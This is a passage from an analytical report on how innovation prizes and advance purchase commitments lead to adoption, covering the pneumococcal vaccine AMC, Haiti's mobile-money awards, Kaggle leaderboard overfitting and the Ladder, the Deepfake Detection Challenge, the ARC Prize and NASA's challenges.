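- **Price.** Manufacturers could charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. Gavi paid most of this and the recipient countries contributed.
- **Quantity.** Each manufacturer promised a number of doses a year, out of a target of 200 million, and could claim the same share of the $1.5 billion.

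For example, a company that promised 50 million doses a year for ten years could claim a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. It would receive this as an extra $3.50 a dose on about the first 107 million of its 500 million doses. Its average price over the ten years would be $4.25 a dose.

The link between money and quantity was important because, as Kremer and colleagues explain, if the AMC had only added a subsidy to each dose, a single manufacturer with a small factory could eventually have collected the entire fund. A bigger factory would only have brought in the money sooner. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) analyses the problem formally and finds that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to the market.

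By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were receiving the vaccine. By 2018 it reached nearly half of the children in those countries, a higher proportion than elsewhere. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it saved about 700,000 lives. The vaccine was clearly adopted on a very large scale, but how much of this was due to the AMC is disputed.

In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argues against the commitment, pointing out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that others were already in development. Poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price. Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the fund, which MSF regards as largely a subsidy to two companies that would have accepted less. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 also delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

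Gavi's own final evaluation agrees with much of this. It found no evidence that the AMC had sped up new vaccines already in development, and judged it fairly ineffective at creating price competition. It also concluded that the scheme had given manufacturers the confidence to expand supply and had helped the vaccine spread faster, although demand might have been high anyway. But MSF blames the shortages on forecasts that were too low, while Gavi's evaluation describes the forecasts as too optimistic, though they may be referring to different years.

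The best available comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Kremer and colleagues found that coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also found much faster uptake than for earlier vaccines, but attributed part of this to other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization.

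Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the AMC, admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of public reviews of their paper, calls for further checks on the estimates. Kremer and colleagues also argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding it up would justify the AMC, but that reasoning would justify almost any way of buying the vaccine. It doesn't show whether the AMC did better than ordinary purchase contracts would have done with the same money. The rotavirus comparison only partly answers this, because the two vaccines differ in other ways.

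The economists have a stronger argument on price. Paying too much wastes some money, while offering too little may leave children without a vaccine. Under their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 per cent chance that the manufacturers would refuse $2. They accept that at least one manufacturer would probably have taken less, since both continued to supply the vaccine at $2.90.

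The donors' promise also could not make a country adopt the vaccine. India, by far the largest eligible country, did not introduce it until 2017, and then in only a few states at first. The AMC probably increased adoption mainly by making enough doses available at a low price to governments that already wanted them.

### Paying for mobile-money transactions in Haiti

A sponsor can also pay a supplier only once people use its product. After an earthquake in January 2010 damaged many of Haiti's banks, the Gates Foundation and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) set up the Haiti Mobile Money Initiative to encourage phone companies to offer accounts for storing and sending money by mobile phone. Bruno (2016), in *Accelerating the deployment of mobile money*, puts the budget at $10 million in prizes and $5 million in grants.

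The first award, of $2.5 million, was for getting a service to market. Later awards depended on the number of transactions. USAID (2012) announced in June that two phone companies, Digicel and Voilà, would share $1.8 million for passing one million transactions, and in July it announced a final $3.2 million for passing five million. The final award equals 80 cents for each of the four million extra transactions.

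Registrations grew quickly, but many customers hardly used their accounts. Bruno reports more than 800,000 registered customers by January 2012, after little more than a year. That was about a tenth of the population, a share that mobile money had taken an average of four years to reach in other countries. GSMA's case study *Haiti Mobile Money* (2012) already warned that the companies still had to build up a large enough group of active users.

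| Date | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Registered customers, both services | More than 800,000 |
| December 2014 | Active customers in the programme's count | 60,751 |
| July 2015 | Digicel customers active within 90 days | 83,000 |
| July 2017 | Digicel customers active within 90 days | 795,000 |

The figure for 2014 comes from WOCCU, the credit-union organisation that ran the programme. WOCCU also counted 10.4 million transactions in total, so Haitians made about half of them in the two and a half years after the last award. Use continued after the prize money ended, but the number of users was fewer than one in 13 of the number who had registered.

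The large increase in active users came later. According to GSMA's *Digicel Haiti MonCash*, Digicel, which had bought Voilà in 2012, relaunched its service in 2015. It focused on transfers between people, changed the commission it paid to the shopkeepers who handle the cash, and held classes for customers. Within two years the service had nearly ten times as many active users. GSMA represents mobile operators and had helped train Digicel's managers, so it is not a neutral source, but the difference from the earlier figures is large.

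The initiative may deserve some credit for this, because without it Digicel might not have had a service to relaunch. Bruno, who worked for a Haitian bank with a competing product, thinks the initiative missed some of its objectives but disrupted the country's financial industry. Several other mobile-payment services followed.

However, the awards were based on the number of transactions, which was the wrong measure. A company can raise that number by signing up people who soon stop using the service, or by encouraging several small payments instead of one. Bruno notes that customers who opened accounts anonymously and with no effort were less likely to become active. Aid agencies also sent large amounts of emergency cash through the phones. Some recipients saw the service as part of an aid programme, and that kind of use tends to end when the aid does.

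The sponsors could have paid part of the money for customers who were still active a year later. The Environmental Protection Agency's delayed second payment worked in a similar way, and the AI Cyber Challenge's integration prizes paid for work beyond the contest. A longer delay gives a better measure of adoption but makes the reward less attractive, because a company has to finance itself in the meantime and may doubt that the sponsor will still be there to pay.

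### How to avoid a commitment to the wrong thing

A sponsor that commits in advance fixes its requirements when it knows least about the possible solutions. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a product close to market may lobby for terms that fit their own approach and exclude their rivals. Once donors have set money aside for a particular disease, the people writing the terms may care more about getting a product out than about saving money.

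Several of the schemes above had terms that limited the damage from a poor choice.

| What may go wrong | Term that helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The leading entry has a hidden flaw | The sponsor may reject any entry during a period of public attack | NIST and SIKE |
| A flaw appears after adoption | The sponsor also approves a backup that works differently | NIST's choice in 2025 of HQC as a second way to agree on keys |
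| The product meets the specification but users don't want it | Users decide whether to order it and pay part of the price | Countries' contributions to the AMC |
| A cheaper or better product arrives later | The sponsor keeps some money for later entrants | The AMC's payment to the Serum Institute of India |

The AMC's reserve only partly worked. The Serum Institute, an Indian manufacturer, won a contract in 2020 with a vaccine priced at about $2 a dose, but it received just 5 per cent of the fund. MSF calculated that Pfizer and GSK were by then charging at least 36 per cent more than the new lowest price. A clause that reopened the price when a cheaper vaccine qualified would have helped, although manufacturers might have asked for more at the start in return.

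An exit term also has to be narrow, or entrants will treat the commitment as worthless. The contract could charge the sponsor a cancellation fee. In the example of a winner that would lose the sponsor $0.2 million, a fee of $0.1 million would let the sponsor withdraw and still give the entrant some compensation. A fee of $0.3 million would lead the sponsor to install a system it would be better off without. The contract could also bar the sponsor from cancelling and then buying a similar system from someone else, since that would bring back the hold-up problem.

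An adopter that commits in advance should compare entries with the system it is using when it decides. If Netflix had promised in 2006 to install the Grand Prize winner, it would have had to deploy a huge blend of models in 2009 to improve star-rating predictions that it no longer cared much about. If it had instead promised to install any method that beat the system then in use by a stated amount, within a stated running cost, it would still have taken the two algorithms from 2007 and could have refused the winner without breaking its promise.

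## How does the design of the test affect whether the winner is usable?

If a sponsor promises to install any entry that beats its current system, and its test is a poor guide to the adopter's work, it may have to install something that doesn't help. An adopter that has made no such promise may also find that the winner doesn't work, but it can decline to install it.

### Training data, leaderboard and hidden test set

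Contests for algorithms usually split the sponsor's data into three parts, as Netflix did. Entrants build their systems on training data that includes the answers. Organizers use the second part to score entries on a public leaderboard and the third, a hidden test set, to pick the winner.

Early contests relied more on participants' honesty. *Academic Competitions* (Escalante and Kruchinina, 2023) describes a series that began in 1999 and at first left participants to evaluate their own solutions. It names a 2003 contest as one of the earliest in machine learning to withhold the test data.

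The contest website Kaggle normally mixes the leaderboard cases with the hidden ones and asks entrants for predictions on all of them, so entrants don't know which cases count towards the final result. In other contests, entrants submit their programs and the organisers run them on cases that no entrant has seen. This takes more work, but it lets the organisers measure speed and memory use, which they can't do from a list of predictions.

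A winner can pass such a test and still fail in use, for several reasons.

| Reason for failure | What happened | How the sponsor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| It fitted the leaderboard | Entrants picked the version that happened to suit the leaderboard's cases | Score it on fresh cases from the same source |
| It exploited a leak | The entry relied on a clue that the adopter will not have | Remove the clue and score it again |
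| The test differed from real conditions | The entry works on the contest's kind of data but not on the adopter's | Score it on cases from the adopter's own work |

### How much luck can a leaderboard reward?

Suppose a leaderboard uses 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and an entry gets about half of them right. Its score will differ a little from its true accuracy, depending on which cases the organisers happened to choose. The typical size of this difference, the standard error, is

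√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points.

Now suppose that entrants submit 1,000 equally good entries. The luckiest will be at the top of the leaderboard. If *k* entries are equally good and their errors are independent, the top score will on average exceed the true accuracy by at most about

standard error × √(2 ln *k*).

For 1,000 entries, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.5 × 3.7, or about 1.9 points, and the actual average is nearer 1.6. With only 100 cases, the standard error would be 5 points and the limit almost 19. Real entries tend to make many of the same mistakes, so luck usually spreads their scores less than the formula implies.

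Luck also tends to inflate each team's displayed score. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, the public leaderboard shows each entrant's highest public score, which is likely to be one of their luckier ones.

A fresh hidden test set removes most of the inflation in the winning score, because an entry that was lucky on the leaderboard is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. A little remains because the sponsor still chooses the highest of many hidden scores. An adopter should therefore be wary of paying much more to install an entry that won by a fraction of a point.

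*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its score there and fell to eighth on the hidden data. Later analysis found that the winner's lead was solid, but the second- and third-place teams could easily have swapped places.

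### The Ladder

Entrants can inflate a score much further if they use each result to plan the next submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the problem. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and then answers each case by majority vote among the kept lists. Each of these lists agrees with the true answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages.

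With 1,000 random lists and 10,000 cases, the final list should score about 57 per cent on the leaderboard. It would still score 50 per cent on any other cases, because the attacker has learned nothing about the problem.

Kaggle makes it harder to overfit to the leaderboard mainly by limiting how often people can submit. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, instead limits what teams can learn from each submission. It shows a new, rounded score only if the entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its old score again.

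Suppose the margin is half a point and a team's best score is 70.0 per cent. Entries that really score 69.1 and 70.3 will both appear as 70.0, so the team can't tell which was better and can't use such small differences to work out the answers. An entry that scores 71.2 will appear as 71.0.

Random lists soon stop producing new information, because every improvement makes the next one less likely. An attacker who submits four times as many lists to an ordinary leaderboard can roughly double the inflation. In the example with 10,000 cases, the same fourfold increase, from 1,000 lists to 4,000, raises Blum and Hardt's limit on the Ladder's error by only about 3 per cent.

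It can be hard to choose a good margin in advance. Blum and Hardt therefore also offer a version that calculates it as

margin = *s* / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of cases and *s* is the standard deviation, across those cases, of the difference between the new entry's errors and those of the best earlier one. If two entries make nearly the same mistakes, *s* is small and a small improvement is enough to count.

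They tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about the quality of photographs. The rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder would have done honest entrants little harm. They also compared the top ten entries on the hidden data and found that, after correcting for multiple comparisons, only two differed significantly from the leader. An adopter could reasonably have chosen whichever was cheapest to install among the leader and the other seven.

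*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a way to exploit the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small samples. The Ladder is also less necessary if the sponsor has a separate hidden test set to decide the winner. It is probably most useful when a leaderboard stays open for years, or when cases are so expensive that the sponsor can afford only one test set.

### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

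In practice, entrants seem to do much less damage than the attack could. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and hidden scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000. They found little sign of overfitting in most of the contests, and even among the best entries the effect was usually less than one percentage point.

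They looked most closely at 34 contests that scored entries by the share of correct answers. Only five had large average gaps between public and hidden scores, and each of these had some other problem:

- One contest had not divided its cases between the public and hidden sets at random.
- Three had a public or hidden set of only 90 to 209 cases.
- One had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people.

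Recordings from the same person resemble one another, so even thousands of recordings in the contest with seven people may be a poor test of how an entry will work on an eighth. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, but a sponsor should also count how many separate people, hospitals or machines the cases come from.

Despite these results, a sponsor may still need a hidden test set. Kaggle's entrants know that hidden scores decide the prizes, so they have little to gain from inflating their public scores. If the public leaderboard decided the winner, more of them might try to exploit it. Blum and Hardt suggest that the results are also good because entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry is clearly better than their last one are, in effect, already following the Ladder's rule.

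### Leaks

A leak is information that helps an entry predict the answers in the contest but won't exist when the adopter uses the entry. The Netflix Prize model that used the number of films a customer rated that day relied on a leak. Leaks are harder to spot than overfitting because the same information usually appears in the hidden test set. An entry that exploits a leak will score well on the data entrants can see and on the hidden set, so comparing the two scores won't expose it.

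The Deepfake Detection Challenge was a contest to recognise videos in which software has replaced a person's face. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) explain in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that nobody who appeared in the training videos also appeared in the test videos made for the contest, since an entry might otherwise have learned which people's faces the organisers had altered. The organisers also added the logos of YouTube channels known for deepfakes to some genuine videos, because a program trained on YouTube data, which the rules prohibited, might take a logo as a sign of a fake.

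*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* warns that entrants may use their leaderboard scores to work out the answers to test cases, then add those cases to their training data.

The people who will use the winning entry are well placed to prevent leaks because they know what information they will have when they use it. They could review the list of inputs before the contest opens and remove any that would arrive too late to use.

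### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook, now Meta, ran this contest with several partners from December 2019 to March 2020 and offered $1 million in prizes. It paid 3,426 actors to appear in videos and used several methods to swap their faces. The 2,114 teams that took part received about 119,000 ten-second clips for training.

The public leaderboard used 4,000 further clips made for the contest. The hidden test set had 10,000 clips, and half of these came from the internet, some fake and some genuine. In both sets, half the clips were fakes.

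Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best entry on the public leaderboard identified 82.56 per cent of clips correctly, while the best on the hidden set identified 65.18 per cent. These figures belong to different programs, though accounts of the contest often present them as one program's accuracy falling by 17 points. The winner, by Selim Seferbekov, had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had been 37th. VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy* gave the public figure as the winners' result.

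Dolhansky and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, with scores for the same programs on both halves of the hidden set. They use log loss, the measure that decided the prizes. For each video, a program states a probability that it is fake, and its log loss is

−ln(probability given to the correct answer),

averaged over all the videos. Lower is better. A program that answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.69.

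| Entry, in order of final rank | Log loss on videos made for the contest | Log loss on real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| WM | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| NTechLab | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| The Medics | 0.22 | 0.66 |

Seferbekov's program typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 82 per cent on the contest's own videos, but about 52 per cent on real ones. NTechLab's program would have beaten the other four if Facebook had tested only on its own videos, but on real ones it did slightly worse than giving every video the same probability. The prize went to a more useful program because the test included real videos.

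Dolhansky and colleagues found that, across all the entries, those that did well on contest videos also tended to do well on real ones. The table may seem to show that skill on one kind of video harms performance on the other, but its five entries had almost the same overall score, so one that did better on contest videos had to do worse on real ones.

The contest also shows how overfitting differs from distribution shift, a difference between the cases used in the test and those met in use. An entry's error in use can be written as

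error in use = leaderboard error + overfitting + distribution shift.

Overfitting is the extra error an entry makes on new cases from the same source as the leaderboard's. Distribution shift is the further increase in error on the adopter's cases. The winners did badly on videos made by other people with other methods. This was mostly distribution shift, since they did well on new contest videos of people who were not in their training data. Another 100,000 test clips of the same actors would have made the scores more precise without revealing the problem.

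Roelofs and colleagues deliberately excluded distribution shift from their study, because Kaggle's public and hidden cases normally come from the same source. Their reassuring results are therefore compatible with the deepfake results, and the researchers suggest that shift may be the more pressing problem.

Later contests faced the same difficulty. *DFGC 2021* (2021) reports that when the organisers of another deepfake contest tested its detectors on other collections of videos, the detectors did poorly, and their contest scores barely predicted which would do better there. *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) describes a contest to recognise artificial background sounds, which tested entries on sounds from generators absent from the training data. This is sensible when the adopter expects new kinds of fakes, although the organisers still have to guess what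 those will be like.

Shift can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model scored poorly on a set of puzzle games, but *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the score tripled when the company's own test software let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. An adopter who would use those settings anyway would have underestimated the model from the official test. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but the example shows that the software used to run a test can matter as much as the cases in it.

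It is unclear whether anyone regularly used the winning deepfake detectors. VentureBeat reports that Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, planned to use the findings to improve the detector it already had. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, in *Deepfake Detection Challenge Pt II*, examined top entries for IQT Labs, a technology research group, aiming to add them to its FakeFinder platform. There seems to be no public record of how far either plan went.

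### How to score what the adopter cares about

Accuracy on a test where half the videos are fake can mislead a company whose users upload very few fakes. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 clips a day, of which 100 are fake. Detector A catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine clips. Detector B catches 70 per cent of fakes but wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of genuine clips. Catching a fake is worth $50 to the platform, and checking a false alarm costs $5.

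| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when half the clips are fake | 94.5% | About 85% |
| Fakes caught each day | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms each day | 999 | About 100 |
| Computing cost each day | $100 | $20 |
| Net value each day | −$595 | About $2,980 |

Detector A would easily win the contest, but the platform would lose money by using it. The organisers could avoid this by ranking entries on

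net value = *v* × fakes caught − *c* × false alarms − running cost,

where *v* is the value of catching a fake and *c* is the cost of checking a false alarm. In practice, the platform could make Detector A flag only the clips it was most certain about, and it might then do as well as B. Entrants should therefore choose that setting before the final test, with the adopter's costs in mind.

Dolhansky and colleagues were well aware of the problem. They note that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake in realistic conditions, and propose a measure that gives extra weight to false alarms:

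weighted precision = TP / (TP + α × FP).

Weighted precision is calculated from TP, the number of fakes correctly flagged, FP, the number of genuine videos wrongly flagged, and α, which adjusts for how much rarer fakes are in practice than in the test. With α set to 100, the winners' weighted precision fell steeply as the programs were set to catch more fakes. The contest still used log loss to award the prizes, because weighted precision can be tiny and rather noisy. Log loss may be a reasonable way to rank entrants, but an adopter would still need to know a program's weighted precision before deciding whether to install it.

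Speed is easier to handle. The deepfake programs had 90 hours to process 10,000 clips on one graphics processor, or about 32 seconds per clip, and most needed only about 3.6 seconds. Facebook's researchers entered without being eligible for a prize, and running-time problems kept their final program out of the results. Discovering such problems during a contest is much better than discovering them after promising to use the program.

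The sponsor also needs the right to use everything that went into the winning entry. Synced (2020) reports that the organisers disqualified All Faces Are Real, the team then in first place, over face images gathered from outside the contest. The team said the images' licence expressly allowed commercial use, and asked why nobody had explained that stricter rules applied to winners. Checking the leading teams' data before the final scoring could have avoided the dispute.

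Maintainability is the hardest quality to score, and it mattered most for the Netflix winner. A sponsor could ask one of the adopter's engineers to install each finalist from its instructions, then update it with a new month of data. The hours spent would roughly measure integration and maintenance costs. Some engineers may be faster than others, so the same person should test all the finalists, in random order. Testing five finalists for two days each would take two working weeks, and the engineer's time would cost little compared with a prize of several hundred thousand dollars.

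### ARC Prize 2025

The ARC Prize is a recent contest with strict limits on computing. It uses ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

ARC Prize offered $700,000 in 2025 for entries that solved at least 85 per cent of the private puzzles. Programs had no internet access, so they could not use the large commercial models, and each submission could use about $50 worth of computing. Scores shown during the contest came from 120 "semi-private" puzzles. After the contest closed, teams had to publish their code and let others use it before the organisers would score their entries, once only, on another 120 private puzzles.

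Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams took part. The winner, NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. Nobody won the grand prize. Outside the contest, the company Poetiq solved 54 per cent at $31 per puzzle, using software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro model repeatedly check and improve its answers.

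| System | Internet access | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle tried | Cost per puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | No | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | Yes | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Yes | 54% | $31 | $57 |

The comparison is inexact because the organisers tested NVARC on the private puzzles and the commercial systems on the semi-private ones, but it still shows why an adopter needs to know the cost as well as the score. Poetiq's software solved 23 more puzzles per hundred than Gemini alone, at an extra cost of about $131 for each additional puzzle solved. It would be worth using only if solving another puzzle were worth more than that.

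The small number of private puzzles also makes the scores somewhat uncertain. NVARC's score has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between fourth place (6.67 per cent) and fifth (6.53 per cent) is not meaningful.

A hidden test set may also be less new to a model than it seems if its puzzles closely resemble public ones. ARC Prize (2025) reports that a Gemini model used the puzzles' usual colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had given it only numbers. The organisers concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training, but could not tell how much this had helped.

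The ARC Prize tests entries on coloured-grid puzzles, which nobody needs solved at work, so it can't show directly whether limits lead to adoption. Its purpose is to produce research that others can build on, and it has had some success at that. NVARC's entry built on the one that won the 2024 contest, which the winning team had also published.

### Do strict limits cost good ideas?

The rule against internet access kept Poetiq's method out of the contest. It would also exclude any idea that is too expensive now but might be cheap in a few years. Nobody can count the ideas lost this way, because people rarely build entries that the rules forbid.

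The limits do not seem to have held back scores for long, however. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles this year and the best entry, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, reached 91.25 per cent. All the winning programs run offline, and anyone can use them.

The system described in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard using a language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. To fit the model onto four modest graphics processors, the developers removed parts of it, stored much of the rest in only three bits per number, and retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. This took a lot of engineering and produced no single new idea about reasoning. But an adopter with limited hardware would have to do much the same work,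 so the effort would be worthwhile in a contest meant to produce a usable system.

A more serious problem is that a prize for the highest score does not reward new ideas that do not yet work well. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the original puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Most solvers followed that approach for the next three years. In 2024, entrants did much better by training a model further on each puzzle while the model was trying to solve it.

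The ARC Prize tries to protect such ideas with separate awards for papers. In 2025 the best paper earned $50,000, twice the prize for the highest score. Accuracy was only one of six criteria, which included novelty and how well the paper explained why the method worked. First prize went to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has just 7 million parameters and solved 8 per cent of the newer puzzles. Another award went to CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and learns from a single puzzle at a time, although it solved only 4 per cent of the newer puzzles and would not have won a prize on score alone.

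These awards can help the main contest too. According to ARC Prize, NVARC's winning system included components based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

Strict limits on computing can favour unusual ideas that need little of it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver they built in 2026 that uses no neural network. It solved 13 per cent of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Because it needed less than five minutes for all 240 contest puzzles, they had time to run NVARC's program as well, and the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the leaderboard. If the contest had allowed unlimited computing, few people would have had much reason to try such a small program.

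A sponsor that wants to install the winner should apply the adopter's real limits to the main prize, and base them on what the adopter will be able to afford when the contest ends. It can offer a smaller prize for promising methods that break those limits or score too low to win. Limits the adopter does not have are harder to justify. For example, a hospital whose computers are always online would gain little from a ban on internet access, unless it needed the ban to keep patients' data private or the test cases secret.

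## What does the sponsor's own organisation have to provide?

An entry can suit the adopter's work and budget and still go unused because nobody in the organisation is responsible for installing it. Gustetic and colleagues conclude from NASA's contests that a winning entry, however good, will probably not enter operations unless the "challenge owner" has the plans, resources and authority to put it there. The challenge owner is the person or team inside the agency whose problem the contest is meant to solve.

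### Five NASA challenges

They draw this conclusion while describing the 2012 contest on positioning the space station's solar arrays. Long, thin supports called longerons hold the arrays in place. When part of a longeron is in sunlight and the next part is in shadow, the two parts expand by different amounts, and the stress can damage the structure. NASA wanted an algorithm that would position the arrays to collect as much power as possible while avoiding such shadows.

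William Spetch of the space-station programme and his team spent several months describing the problem and adapting simulations that entrants could use to test their work. The contest ran for only three weeks. It drew 459 competitors, who made 2,185 submissions, and cost $109,600, including over $40,000 in prizes. NASA estimated that similar work by its own staff would have cost more than $240,000.

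The contest had a hard-working owner and good entries, but it was mainly a pilot, with no plan to put a winner into operation. The results mostly gave the station's engineers ideas for improving the tools they already had. The apparent saving of $130,000 is doubtful, because the programme might never have paid its own staff to write an algorithm it had no plan to use.

A team at NASA's Langley Research Center got more direct help from a contest that opened later that year. The team was testing Kevlar and Vectran straps for inflatable structures and needed to measure how far they stretched at up to 125°C. Instruments that touched the straps damaged them, and optical methods failed when the fibres twisted and bulged. The three winners, who shared $20,000, suggested fixing a strip of rubber beside the strap, measuring the rubber, and working out the strap's stretch from that. The team judged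 the method immediately useful for its own project and for others.

The Langley team could presumably try this in its own laboratory without asking another department. But a strip of rubber also costs almost nothing to integrate and needs far less checking than software that controls an occupied space station's power supply. The two cases therefore can't show how much the owner's authority alone mattered.

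| Challenge | Prize money | What NASA could do with a good entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar arrays, 2012 | Over $40,000 | No plan for operational use | Ideas for improving existing tools |
| Strap strain, 2012–13 | $20,000 | Use it in the owner's own tests | A method the team judged immediately useful |
| Pressure inside the skull, 2012–13 | $15,000 | Develop it further for use on astronauts | Two winners and a clearer plan for development |
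| Lunar lander, 2006–09 | $2 million | Hire the winners to build vehicles | Contracts for two companies |
| Strong Tether, 2005–11 | $2 million, not won | Little in the near future | No entry better than products on sale |

The skull-pressure contest was for ways to monitor astronauts without surgery or a needle in the spine. One winning method used ultrasound. The space station already had an ultrasound machine, so NASA might avoid sending up new equipment, but it still had development work to do.

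In the lunar lander contest, teams flew rockets that took off vertically, landed accurately at another spot and then flew back. The companies Masten and Armadillo won the main prizes and later received NASA contracts to develop vehicles that could carry experiments on short flights into space. NASA had both a further use for the winners' abilities and the money to pay for them. In 2014 it also agreed to help Masten develop a cargo lander for the Moon, but without providing funding. Masten went bankrupt in 2022 without having landed anything on the Moon.

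The Strong Tether Challenge asked for a cable material almost 25 times better than the best on the market, for an eventual lift into space. More than ten teams tried and none beat existing products, so NASA cancelled it. A better internal owner would not have helped much, because the technology still needed basic research. NASA judged that a prize is a poor way to obtain such technology, partly because the people who can do that research may not be the engineers who enter contests to build things.

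In their summary table, Gustetic and colleagues credit the strap, lander and solar-array challenges with operational use at NASA, but their text doesn't describe regular use in any of the three cases. They report the team's opinion of the method for the straps and contracts to develop vehicles for the landers.

A later figure has the same weakness. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), NASA's Lynn Buquo said that over 90 per cent of the agency's more than 300 challenges had produced "useable" solutions. The solar-array algorithms were presumably usable too. Buquo also said that the challenge owner has to fund the contest and that NASA checks the outcome a year later. Both are good rules, and a team that spends its own money is more likely to want the result. But the Langley director's discretionary fund paid for the strap contest, so a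 team can value a result without having paid for it.

It can also be unclear who has the authority to put a winning entry into use, although agencies have procedures for approving the contest itself. Hoyt Battey of the Department of Energy estimated at the workshop that a prize there would need seven or eight signatures. The Federation of American Scientists lists uncertainty about who must sign off among the reasons agencies are slow to adopt new methods. Before the launch, a sponsor could find out who must approve the use of the winning entry and ask that person what evidence would be enough.

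### Why some NASA scientists ignored the solutions

Giving staff the authority to use an entry helps little if they don't want to use it. In *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, Lifshitz-Assaf (2018) followed 98 scientists, engineers and other staff in and around NASA's space life sciences directorate from 2009 to 2012. She did 104 interviews, attended meetings and read project documents to see what people did with outside ideas as well as what they said about them.

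The NASA directorate put 14 of its most important research problems on three contest websites, offering $15,000 to $30,000 for each winning solution. NASA's own specialists wrote the problem statements, judged the entries and decided whether to use them. They considered three problems solved and six partly solved. Over the same period, the usual research methods produced no major advance on any of the 14, though the comparison is harsh on those methods because such projects normally take three to five years.

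The best result was a way to forecast solar storms, which can endanger astronauts. Existing methods gave one or two hours' warning and were correct about half the time. A semi-retired radio engineer in New Hampshire found a method that gave eight hours' warning with 75 per cent accuracy, and it did even better when NASA tested it.

Managers expected everyone to be pleased, but one leading scientist called the idea of continuing with such contests "quite a slap in the face". Staff first complained about legal, technical and purchasing problems. Managers fixed these fairly easily, but the resistance continued.

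| Response | Share of staff | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Opened their work completely | 13% | Shared problems and data, and used outside solutions |
| Opened parts of it | 30% | Combined outside solutions with their usual research |
| Pretended to take part | 22% | Offered minor problems and set the solutions aside |
| Refused openly | 11% | Avoided the contests and left solutions untested |
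| Had little involvement | 24% | Were not much affected |

A sponsor could easily miss the people who only pretended to support the contests, because they praised the contests and submitted problems to them. But one of these people, a lead scientist, could not find a winning solution or remember where he had put it. In another laboratory, some members did not know that their leaders were taking part.

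Lifshitz-Assaf attributes the difference to how people saw their profession. Many had joined NASA to solve hard problems themselves, and felt that a contest gave the best part of their job to strangers. Others came to see themselves as "solution seekers", whose job was to find an answer wherever it might be. Age, education, seniority and profession did not explain how people responded, but those who had moved between projects and disciplines were more likely to welcome outside work. Their responses also did not depend on how successful the contests had been at finding them solutions, which supports Gustetic and colleagues' view that a good entry is not enough.

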